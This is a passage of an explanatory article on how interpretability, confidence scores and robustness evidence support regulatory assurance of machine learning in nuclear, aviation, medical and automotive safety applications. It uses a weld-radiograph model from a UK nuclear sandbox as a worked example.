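# Interpretability and confidence measures for machine learning in regulated safety applications

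## Why a trained model cannot be assured like ordinary software

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a machine learning model arrives at its output. A confidence measure is a number that expresses how likely the output is to be right. Both matter most in industries such as nuclear power, aviation, medical devices and road vehicles, where a wrong output can injure people and a regulator must approve a system before it is used. Engineers in those industries have spent decades working out how to show that software is safe, and their method depends on tracing each requirement to the code that meets it. A trained model has no such code, so developers now present explanations and confidence measures as part of their evidence instead.

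### From an image to a score

In ordinary programming a person writes the rules, whereas in machine learning a person writes a general formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs match a collection of examples. This is called supervised learning if each example comes with the right answer, or label. The formula with its final weights is the trained model. An ML component is a trained model used inside a larger system that also contains sensors, conventional software, other safeguards and people.

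Most models that read images are neural networks, whose life *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) divides into a learning phase and an inference phase. Inference is the easier one to picture. A radiograph reaches the network as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies those values by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function; the next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on. For a yes-or-no task the last layer produces a single number, z, and a final step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

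$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The confidence score s is 0.5 when z is 0, 0.88 when z is 2 and 0.02 when z is −4. A score of 0.88 does not necessarily mean an 88% chance of being right, and somebody has to check the scores against real outcomes to find out. The developer then picks a threshold, and the system flags any image that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed defects but increases false alarms.

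Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights. The algorithm repeatedly runs training examples through the network, computes a loss (a measure of how far the outputs fall from the labels) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights usually stay fixed after training. Some systems keep learning while in use, but *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), concludes that these are infeasible to assure in most cases, because the developer would have to show that every possible later change is safe.

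Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use training data to set the model's weights and validation data, often a sample from the same pool, to monitor training. They hold back test data until the end to estimate performance. Separating the sets guards against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely, including their noise, that it performs badly on new ones. Developers can easily weaken this protection by repeatedly adjusting a model after testing it on the same images, because the test set gradually becomes training data. Adelard points out that even if the sets are kept separate, training and test data from one collection share its flaws, which a good test result cannot reveal.

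### How engineers assure conventional software

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, is a strict form of the usual method. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes what it requires for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. Developers must trace system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code. They must be able to follow every system requirement to code and test cases, and every piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires similar links and adds one from the software requirements to the system's hazards.

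Suppose a requirement states that a pump must stop when pressure rises above 150 bar, and the code compares the pressure with 150. A tester tries 149, 150 and 151 but has little reason to try 80 or 112, because anyone who reads the code can see that it treats all pressures below the limit alike. If the plant later lowers the limit to 140, the engineers can use trace records to find which parts of the program the change affects, which is one of the uses NASA lists for such records. They repeat the tests for those parts, run a check on the rest and keep most of their old evidence.

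In UK nuclear practice, a computer-based safety system needs two kinds of support: excellence in how the developer produced it, and independent measures that build confidence in the result. Both work best when engineers carefully build the designer's intent into the software and a reviewer can see that they have done so.

### What training breaks

A flaw in a weld cannot be specified by an exact condition such as "above 150 bar". A developer can require a model to find lack of fusion, where the weld metal has failed to join the metal beside it, but no list of pixel values defines what that looks like on film. Adelard argues that a team that could state the right output for every possible input could probably write a conventional program instead. A team that cannot do this collects examples, which become the working specification. A wrong label is then an error in the requirements, and a type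 of defect missing from the examples is a missing requirement. There may be no document in which a reviewer would notice that gap.

Tracing requirements to code also fails for neural networks. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) observes that a neural network's code is not comparable to classical code, and looks for substitutes that could be linked to requirements. The program that does the multiplying and adding is ordinary software, and engineers can still check that it will not crash. But much the same program would run whether the network detected cracks or cats. The weights determine which it detects, and no one can tell from a weight what requirement it implements.

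Structural coverage, a standard check on software tests, is not meaningful for neural networks. It measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, so a low figure for a conventional program shows that some branches have not been tested. But every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

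Testing more images is of limited help. A greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256 to the power of one million forms, a number with over 2.4 million digits. Conventional programs can also have enormous input spaces, and testers cope by concentrating on boundaries, as with the pump. Adelard says this fails for learned models because the team may be unable to find the boundaries and because behaviour between them may be irregular. Models have failed on inputs far from any obvious edge case. Correct answers on two similar films do not guarantee a correct answer on a third film that lies between them.

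A trained model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. If the pump stops at the wrong pressure, an engineer corrects one line, but if a weld model overlooks a certain kind of pore, the developer adds examples of it and retrains the model. The new weights can alter the output on any film, including those that the old model read correctly. Suppose the old model misses 20 of 200 test defects and the retrained one misses 15. The retrained model is still worse for the plant if 8 of those 15 are large cracks that the old model caught. Even the order of the training examples can change the result significantly, so Adelard expects almost any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation.

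Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for helicopter and avionics manufacturers, insist that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, since the model responds consistently to inputs like those it was trained on. Adelard describes irregular behaviour, but both accounts can be true. The error rate can be quite stable across many ordinary inputs, even though nobody can tell in advance which inputs will produce the errors. Adelard therefore finds it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random, although a fixed model given the same film will fail in the same way each time.

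Engineers can therefore argue that they have found and removed the faults that matter in the pump, but for the weld model they can only estimate an error rate. That estimate applies only within the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system should work and for which evidence exists. Adelard judges that, for all but the simplest applications, an ML component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, so the surrounding system has to tolerate or catch its errors. This is the opinion of experienced assessors rather than a measured result, but they have concrete reasons for it.

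Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that existing certification standards may be inadequate for machine learning and that analysing the model in isolation is not enough. Their test case is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centre line after touchdown. Instead of tracing requirements to code, they build a structured argument that the intended behaviour is right, that the system delivers it, and that anything else the system contains causes no unacceptable harm.

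### Claims, arguments and evidence

Nuclear regulation has long relied on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ONR's *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors, divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that someone can verify, such as that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The dutyholder, the organisation responsible for the site, writes and owns the case, as ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) restates. ONR does not prescribe a notation, but it expects dutyholders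 to be open about the case's weak points and uncertainties.

A safety case can accommodate a trained model because it requires good reasons to believe a claim but does not prescribe their form. It therefore depends heavily on the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A test in which a model found 90% of the defects is evidence, but showing that welds leaving the workshop are sound takes much more, starting with a reason to think that the test films resemble the workshop's films.

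### Three different questions

People who ask for assurance about a model's output may be asking any of three questions, and they often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

People assessing a model may want to know why it gave a particular output. If the model is interpretable, such as a short decision tree, they can follow its workings to find out. For other models, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation after training. The value of that explanation depends on its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects what the model computed, regardless of how plausible it looks.

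A confidence score shows how likely a model's output is to be right only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are right.

Or they may want to know whether the model is robust, meaning that it will keep its required performance under the variations, disturbances and input errors that may occur in use. The usual worry is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train and test the model and the data it receives in service.

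A hypothetical case from Adelard shows how much the answers can differ. Developers want a model to find anomalies in medical radiographs. Most of the positive examples come from one hospital, whose name appears on the image, and the model learns to detect the name. We can add invented numbers to this case. Hospital A is a specialist centre where 90% of films show an anomaly, compared with 10% at hospital B. The model scores every film from A at 0.9 and every film from B at 0.1.

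Those scores are perfectly calibrated. Nine in ten of the films that score 0.9 do show an anomaly, and test data from the same two hospitals will confirm it. That result does not reveal that the model uses no information about the patient. A faithful explanation would reveal this by highlighting the hospital's name, but it would not show how often the output is right. Suppose hospital A then opens a routine screening clinic where only 5% of films show an anomaly. The model still gives them 0.9 and is right one time in twenty. The calibration check gave no sign that this would happen, and although the explanation gave a careful reader reason to worry, it did not show how large the drop would be. A model could also keep its accuracy across a hundred hospitals while its scores run too high at all of them and no one can explain any single output.

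### A model that reads weld radiographs

Weld films also carry identification markings, so the same problem could arise in industry. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which UK regulators and nuclear companies worked through a proposed weld-reading model in some detail. A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and companies examine together how to assure a new technology before anyone deploys it. This one ran from 4 September 2025 to 31 March 2026 and, by ONR's count, involved more than 20 people from ten organisations. The project aimed to speed up safe deployment of machine learning in nuclear installations and to move gradually from applications with low autonomy and low safety significance to more demanding ones.

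The project looked at two uses of supervised, static models: reading weld radiographs and characterising nuclear waste. For each use, participants held short online workshops and then spent a full day discussing a mock assurance case in person. The case made three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that it meets them in the future. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team would assess any real application.

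The weld proposal came from Rolls-Royce Submarines and from NNB Generation Company, the Hinkley Point C developer. Today a person examines each film for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion, because a bad weld can leak radioactive material. Under the proposal one ML component would sort films into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would separate defects that need action from acceptable ones. A qualified radiographer would review the films with actionable defects and only periodically sample the cleared ones. The target is a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects at a 95% confidence level, which ONR gives as the current industry standard. (Confidence here means statistical confidence in a test result, which has nothing to do with the model's confidence score.)

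The developers train and test the models only on images of defects. The test can therefore estimate how many defects a model finds, but not how often it would flag a sound weld. Sound welds make up nearly all of the welds to be inspected.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a site takes 20,000 weld radiographs a year and 1% of them show a rejectable defect, which gives 200 defective welds and 19,800 sound ones. A single model scores each radiograph and either flags or clears it. A model that cleared every radiograph would be right 99% of the time but miss all 200 defects, so overall accuracy is close to worthless as a measure here. The miss rate, the share of real defects that the model fails to flag, is far more informative. False alarms also matter, because flagging even 5% of the sound welds would send 990 of them to the radiographer.

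Suppose also that a later ultrasonic inspection, which the sandbox proposal does not include, catches 90% of the defects that the model misses. With a miss rate of 10%, the model would pass 20 defective welds a year, and two of them would get through both inspections. An ultrasonic method that finds 90% of defects in general could find a smaller share of those the model misses, if flaws that barely show on film are also hard to detect with ultrasound.

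## What regulators ask for, and why

The people who approve the weld model, work beside it or investigate its failures need to know more than its miss rate. Regulators have written at length about what else these people should be told, but little of what they say about explanation is binding law. Some of it is in proposed rules, which are not binding until an authority adopts them. Much more is in guidance, which describes what a regulator would like to see but usually lets an applicant satisfy the law in another way. Some is in discussion papers, which do not commit regulators or applicants to anything.

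### Who needs the information

Assessors must judge a design before anyone relies on it. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advise developers to document why a system is safe in terms that users, developers and regulators can all understand. They argue that nobody can demonstrate the safety of the whole system without understanding how its AI part may fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

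The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that a model can pick up features peculiar to the study data, especially if different groups of patients attended different sites. Developers may struggle to notice this when people cannot interpret the variables the model uses. Adelard's model that learned to read the hospital's name is an example.

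Operators have to know when to step in. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits in their control systems and readily notice when one malfunctions, but they cannot do this with a neural network. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC worry that some operators will second-guess everything such a system does, while others will trust it so completely that they stop being an effective backup. Control rooms may therefore need new displays that show uncertainty, and alarms for questionable performance.

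Investigators have to reconstruct failures. The nuclear regulators expect the causes to be hard to determine, because nobody can yet trace clearly how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to record data for this purpose and for monitoring the system in use. If a weld that the model had cleared started to leak three years later, an investigator would want the film exactly as the model received it, and the version of the weights, the score and the threshold used for that inspection. With invented numbers, a score of 0.38 against a threshold of 0.40 would lead the investigator to question the threshold, while a score of 0.01 would suggest that the model did not respond to the flaw. If the plant had since retrained the model and kept only the word "cleared", nobody could tell which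 had happened.

Finally, anyone who deploys a model has to know the limits of its use. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a team that wants to move a model from one type of metal weld to another, in a different environment. The team must first understand what data the model was trained on and what limits follow from that. In the FDA's medical example, a model suggests a rare form of a disease as a diagnosis, and the doctor should know if the training data included only a few patients with that form.

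### Nuclear power

The three nuclear regulators state that their 2024 paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. Nuclear operators must instead meet the older, more general duty to demonstrate that they control their risks adequately. The regulators advise operators to start with existing nuclear standards, identify where those standards do not fit an AI system, and then deal with the remaining risk. For an AI system that helps control-room staff make decisions, for instance, an operator would apply the existing standards for control rooms, software safety and the classification of systems, and concentrate on what they leave out.

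The paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC contains no explainability test that a model must pass. The regulators recommend dividing a system into smaller modules, partly because engineers can then trace a fault to its source, whereas a single large model may be difficult to interrogate or diagnose. They also remind developers that the simplest suitable technology is usually best, which may mean using no AI.

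The regulators know of no method for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure, so they look for confidence in the system around it. Conventional software can restrict the component's outputs to a safe range, or an independent system can deal with the consequences of a wrong output. For robustness, the regulators recommend continuously monitoring the data for changes and carefully checking a model before using it in new conditions.

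How much scrutiny a system receives depends on what its failure could do and how much autonomy it has. The effects of a failure may be indirect. In one example from the paper, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and identifies jobs that the plant could do less often. Less maintenance could lead to more turbine trips, which shut down the reactor and place extra demands on its protection systems. An engineer who asked only whether the model performs a safety function would miss this risk.

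The UK has since added research but no rules. ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* web page presents two commissioned documents, the Adelard study and a route map for regulating and deploying machine learning in the civil nuclear industry. The route map suggests a programme of work for ONR and warns that its success depends on research elsewhere in the nuclear and AI industries, because the technology is still immature. A UK operator can use both documents to anticipate an inspector's questions. Neither changes what the operator must prove, and approval in one country does not guarantee approval in another.

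### Aviation

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two audiences for explanations. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need technical explanations to debug a model, justify its behaviour or work out what went wrong. Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explanations to interpret an output and act on it.

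EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, puts explanations for development and for use after operations under AI assurance. It puts operational explanations under human factors, with interface design and error management. This separation makes sense because a pilot on final approach has a few seconds to absorb a cue and an investigator may have months, so an explanation that suits one could be useless to the other.

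EASA leaves the choice of interpretability technique open. Bezzecchi and colleagues list options that include a more interpretable model, heatmaps (images that highlight the areas that most influenced an output) and rules extracted from a neural network. If the model's logic can't be fully understood, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk. It is more demanding about robustness, requiring applicants to test the model on independent data that reflect operational conditions, examine its response to noise and abnormal situations, and put quantified bounds on how well its performance carries over to new inputs. EASA will also initially refuse ML components at levels A and B, the two most critical grades of aviation software and hardware.

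None of these expectations is yet a finished rule specific to AI. EASA describes Issue 02 as a set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, although the agency may refer to them in individual certification projects. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first proposed rules in NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment" on AI trustworthiness. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and that September AVweb reported from EASA's AI conference that the agency had not yet issued its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

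EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the paper to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), symbolic AI (which works from explicit logic and knowledge) and advanced automation. In some of these operations, the human user may be remote or absent. An operational explanation then has no immediate reader, so more must depend on evidence gathered before approval and records kept afterwards.

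EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It applies the same principle to AI tools used inside aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it needs qualification if people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check. Under this principle, the sandbox's weld proposal would need more evidence for the films that the model clears, because the radiographer would only sample them.

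The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual projects towards general policy. Its early test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. The application was deliberately undemanding, since a pilot always decides whether to follow the network's advice.

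The FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these are:

- precision, meaning how closely outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- expected error in use
- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good the output is
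- sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the valid range of inputs

This list includes confidence and robustness but not explanation. The FAA's roadmap has a looser version of an explanation requirement, under which applicants must show that people can understand or oversee the system's decisions, so showing oversight alone may be enough. The FAA also has reservations about ED-324/ARP6983, the joint standard that European and American bodies have been drafting, because it focuses more on how a team develops a model than on the model that ends up in the aircraft. A manufacturer selling on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

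### Medicine

US regulations already require a device's labelling to give its intended users the information they need to operate it safely. To meet this requirement, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers of AI devices explain what the model's output means and how to use it, describe the data behind the model, and list its known limitations. It also recommends that they report performance for important groups of patients and include confidence intervals, which show how far a result could differ from the true value by chance. The FDA will generally not accept a single best estimate as the basis for the main analysis.

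The draft covers uncertainty in more detail than the nuclear or aviation documents do. Reviewers want to know how much a device's output varies when the same or different operators repeat a measurement. For devices that give a continuous risk score, the FDA lists calibration plots among the ways to evaluate them. It also recommends that developers test robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, in proportion to the risk.

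The FDA recommends analyzing the images that a device automatically rejects for poor quality, because some of them may show difficult cases. It gives the example of two skin-disease detectors with identical diagnostic models, one of which rejects more images. That one may appear more accurate only because it has avoided the hard cases. The same recommendation would apply equally well to weld films.

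The FDA treats explanation displays as optional. It accepts that they can make a model more transparent, but warns that poorly designed or unvalidated ones could significantly mislead users. It advises developers who include them to test them with the intended users. This advice is sensible, and requiring explanations in every case would be in some tension with it.

The document was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on the second-priority list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the priorities for completion in fiscal 2027. It will remain non-binding even in final form. According to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, two industry associations want changes, objecting that the draft is written for complex devices and takes no account of simpler ones.

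US law comes closest to requiring explanation in an exemption for decision-support software, which dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), software that gives recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the professionals must not have to rely primarily on the software. A developer who cannot meet these conditions may still sell the product, but must go through device regulation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a medical counterpart of the weld model would be a device however well its outputs were explained.

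The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. Frier Levitt reports that, to support independent review, the agency recommends that developers state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. This information is mostly about the product as a whole and need not include a reason for each output or an account of what individual weights do. The National Law Review notes that the FDA will now also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor who has thirty seconds to act may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

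In the UK, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) appeared on 10 September. The commission advises the medicines regulator, the MHRA, but has no statutory power, so its recommendations are not binding. The government is due to respond. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that the recommendations include a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) reports that the commission also found that public support depends on strong safety standards, human oversight and transparency about when AI is in use. Telling patients that a hospital uses AI is much less demanding than explaining what the AI did.

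### Road vehicles and general standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a document specifically for carmakers, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. "PAS" means publicly available specification, an early form of standard that ISO must eventually convert into a full one or withdraw. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The document builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are still inadequate on the road, such as a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian in low sun.

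Under ISO/PAS 8800, a developer derives the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's. The developer then justifies the data and design, tests the result, plans for monitoring on the road, and connects all of this in an assurance argument. Robustness is central because the weather, light and traffic a car meets vary widely. Explainability is one of several properties that can support the argument.

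ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, applies across industries. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes according to how well existing functional safety standards can handle them. Class I fits those standards. Class II does not fully fit them, but developers can identify further properties and methods to fill the gap. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The weld model would probably belong in Class II, and its developers could then include transparency and robustness among the properties in their safety argument. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements and worked examples.

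### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Articles 13, 14 and 15 cover explanation, human oversight and robustness for systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for its deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and the circumstances that could affect it. "Where applicable", they must also describe any capabilities the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

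Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They need to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and be able to override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and may use backup systems to do so. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require a calibrated confidence score for each output.

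The Act as passed in 2024 applied these articles from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include certain safety components in electricity supply. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, the date was 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should confirm the date for their own product in the current consolidated text before relying on the extra time.

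Although the three articles do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, the Act obliges EU lawmakers to take them into account when writing rules for those sectors. EASA therefore presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Articles 13 to 15.

### No required explanation method

None of the documents above requires a particular explanation technique, such as a heatmap or a ranking of the most influential inputs, though many developers believe otherwise. The documents describe what a person must be able to understand or do, and the developer has to choose a means and defend it. An untested heatmap would therefore do very little to meet the requirements, but a plain statement of the conditions in which a model fails could help considerably.

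| Sector | Main document and status | Explanation | Confidence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC: neither requirements nor guidance | A documented safety basis and an understanding of how the system may fail | Possible displays of uncertainty and alarms | Monitoring for change; checks before use in new conditions |
| Aviation, EU | EASA concept papers: early guidance. NPA 2025-07: proposed rule | Separate explanations for engineers or investigators and for operational users | Quantified bounds on performance with new inputs | Tests with noise, abnormal situations and independent data |
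| Aviation, US | FAA: agreement project by project | Decisions that people can understand or oversee | Statistical assessment of output quality | Sensitivity to changes in input |
| Medical devices, US | FDA 2025 draft guidance | Meaning of outputs and known limits; testing of any explanation display | Confidence intervals; calibration plots for some risk scores | Tests with foreseeable changes |
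| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800: voluntary specification | One property that can support the assurance argument | Evidence chosen by the developer | Evidence across expected driving conditions |
| High-risk AI, EU | AI Act, Articles 13–15: law, with phased dates | Enough transparency to interpret outputs | Declared accuracy levels and metrics | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies |

### Whether proven performance is enough

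Some people doubt that regulators should ask for explanations if a model has performed well in rigorous tests. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine, careful evidence of a model's accuracy and reliability matters more than an account of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone understood its mechanism, and patients benefited. Requiring explanations could do harm if it leads a hospital to choose a less accurate model or gives doctors a persuasive but false account of a wrong output.

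The FDA has begun to explore a similar idea for medical devices that use generative AI. A discussion paper from August 2026 raises the possibility of assessing these devices by their competence, as authorities assess physicians. Developers would first run benchmark tests of knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, and then confirm performance in real or representative clinical conditions (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no policy. Still, the comparison has force, because authorities assess physicians without examining how their brains work.

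A test proves a model's accuracy only under the conditions tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers test a model for detecting weld defects on 500 X-ray films of defective welds, ten of which came from a portable X-ray source. The model misses five of those ten and 45 of the other 490, so its overall miss rate is 10%. The site then switches entirely to the portable source. If the model continues to miss half of the defects on those films, it will pass about 100 defective welds a year instead of 20. The 10% miss rate was correct for the mix of films in the test, but the site no longer produces that mix.

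Performance testing would have been more informative if the developers had reported results for each X-ray source separately, though ten films are too few for a firm figure. Separate reporting also works only for factors that somebody thought to record. A faithful explanation may expose a factor that nobody recorded, as with the hospital's name, and the developers can then test for it.

What a regulator should require therefore depends largely on how soon users find out that a model was wrong. If every output is checked promptly and independently, users will soon notice a drop in performance, and the case for requiring explanations is fairly weak. The weld proposal has no such check for most cleared films, so a missed crack could stay hidden for years. A regulator can reasonably insist there that the developers investigate what the model relies on before anyone uses it. It is much less clear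 whether the radiographer also needs an explanation for every film. That depends on whether the explanations would help to catch the model's mistakes.

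## Setting a performance target and working out how much testing it needs

A 10% miss rate might be acceptable for a model that suggests which films a radiographer should read first, but not for one that decides which films go unread. Developers therefore have to decide what the model will do, and what else will catch its mistakes, before they can set a performance target. The target then determines how many test films they need, which for rare defects can be more than a plant produces in a decade.

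### The role given to the model

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC place AI systems on a chart with two axes: how much a failure would matter for safety or security, and how much autonomy the system has. Splitting each axis in two gives four regions.

| | AI assists a person's decision | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region one: more flexibility in deployment | Region two: less time for people to correct a fault |
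| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region three: people can verify outputs before acting on them, and need a robust way to do so | Region four: people may not have time to verify outputs, so the AI must work or a more robust system must limit the harm |

Tools that help design or maintain safety systems may fall in region three, and AI-optimised control and protection algorithms in region four. The regulators offer the chart as one way to think about risk and do not say how to quantify it.

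The weld model belongs in region three or four because a bad weld can leak radioactive material. The plant has plenty of time to check a film, which suggests region three. But outputs in region three need robust verification, and most cleared films do not get it, so the model has nearly as much autonomy over those films as a system in region four.

### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

Aircraft engineers set an upper limit on the average probability of each hazardous event and divide it among the components that could cause the event. They have done this only for hardware, because software standards rely on careful development instead of failure probabilities. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends the method to an ML component that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. Pilots also watch for the signs, so losing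 the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard, allows four failures per 10,000 flights from missed signs. Pai halves this to two per 10,000, assuming an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two signs.

The same reasoning gives a target for the weld model. All the weld numbers in this section are invented, apart from the industry's 90% detection target. Suppose the plant can tolerate 0.2 undetected defects a year, or one every five years. As in the earlier example, it has 200 defective welds a year and ultrasonic inspection catches 90% of the model's misses. If m is the model's miss rate, then:

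$$200 \times m \times 0.10 \le 0.2, \quad\text{so}\quad m \le 0.01$$

The model can therefore miss at most 1% of defects, or two a year. A model that only just met the industry's 90% target would let ten times the tolerable number past both inspections. Without ultrasonic inspection, the model could miss at most 0.1% of defects.

This calculation assumes that the radiographer confirms every real defect the model flags. If the radiographer wrongly dismissed 1% of them, about two more defects a year would reach the ultrasonic inspection, and the plant would exceed its limit even if the model met its target. A real plant would have to divide the allowance between the model and the radiographer.

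The calculation also fails if both inspections tend to miss the same defects. Suppose ultrasound misses 20 of the 200 defects. If its misses are independent of the model's two misses, an average of 0.2 defects a year will get past both inspections. If the model's two misses are both among the 20, both defects will get through, even though ultrasound still finds 90% of all defects. The overlap may be smaller than this, because radiographs show rounded pores well and ultrasound is generally good at finding flat flaws.

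In practice, a system's misses can be far from independent. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) calculates that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 99.1% of the time. It then examines published results from systems that track pedestrians in video. One system missed about 24% of the appearances of people across all the frames, and it lost about 22% of people for more than 80% of their time in view. If the misses had been random, almost everyone would have been detected in most frames, which suggests that the system kept missing the same people.

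A second neural network trained on the same films would therefore be a poor substitute for ultrasound. Adelard notes that developers can create some variety between networks by reordering the training data or using different parts of it, but cannot predict how much this will help. Networks trained on the same wrong labels, or on data missing the same type of defect, are likely to make the same errors.

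### Choosing the operating point

The operating point is the balance between missed defects and false alarms that developers choose when they set the model's threshold. Suppose that at one setting the model flags 99% of defective welds (its sensitivity) and 5% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). It then flags 198 of the 200 defective welds and 990 of the 19,800 sound ones, so the radiographer receives 1,188 films, of which only one in six shows a defect.

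This is still far fewer than 20,000. The model clears the other 18,812 films, two of which show defects. If the radiographer rereads a random 5% of the cleared films, the sample will include a missed defect in only about one year in ten. Periodic sampling is therefore a very weak check on a miss rate this low.

Tightening the target to 0.1% could increase the radiographer's workload. If the false-alarm rate rose to 20% as a result, the radiographer would receive about 4,160 films, of which one in 21 would show a defect. ONR advises considering this trade-off when defining the system's requirements. Settling it early also matters statistically, because a developer who picks the threshold after seeing the test results has used the test films to tune the model.

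To measure the false-alarm rate, the sandbox developers would have to add sound welds to their test set. A random sample of 1,000 would be enough to measure a 5% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

### How many defective films a test needs

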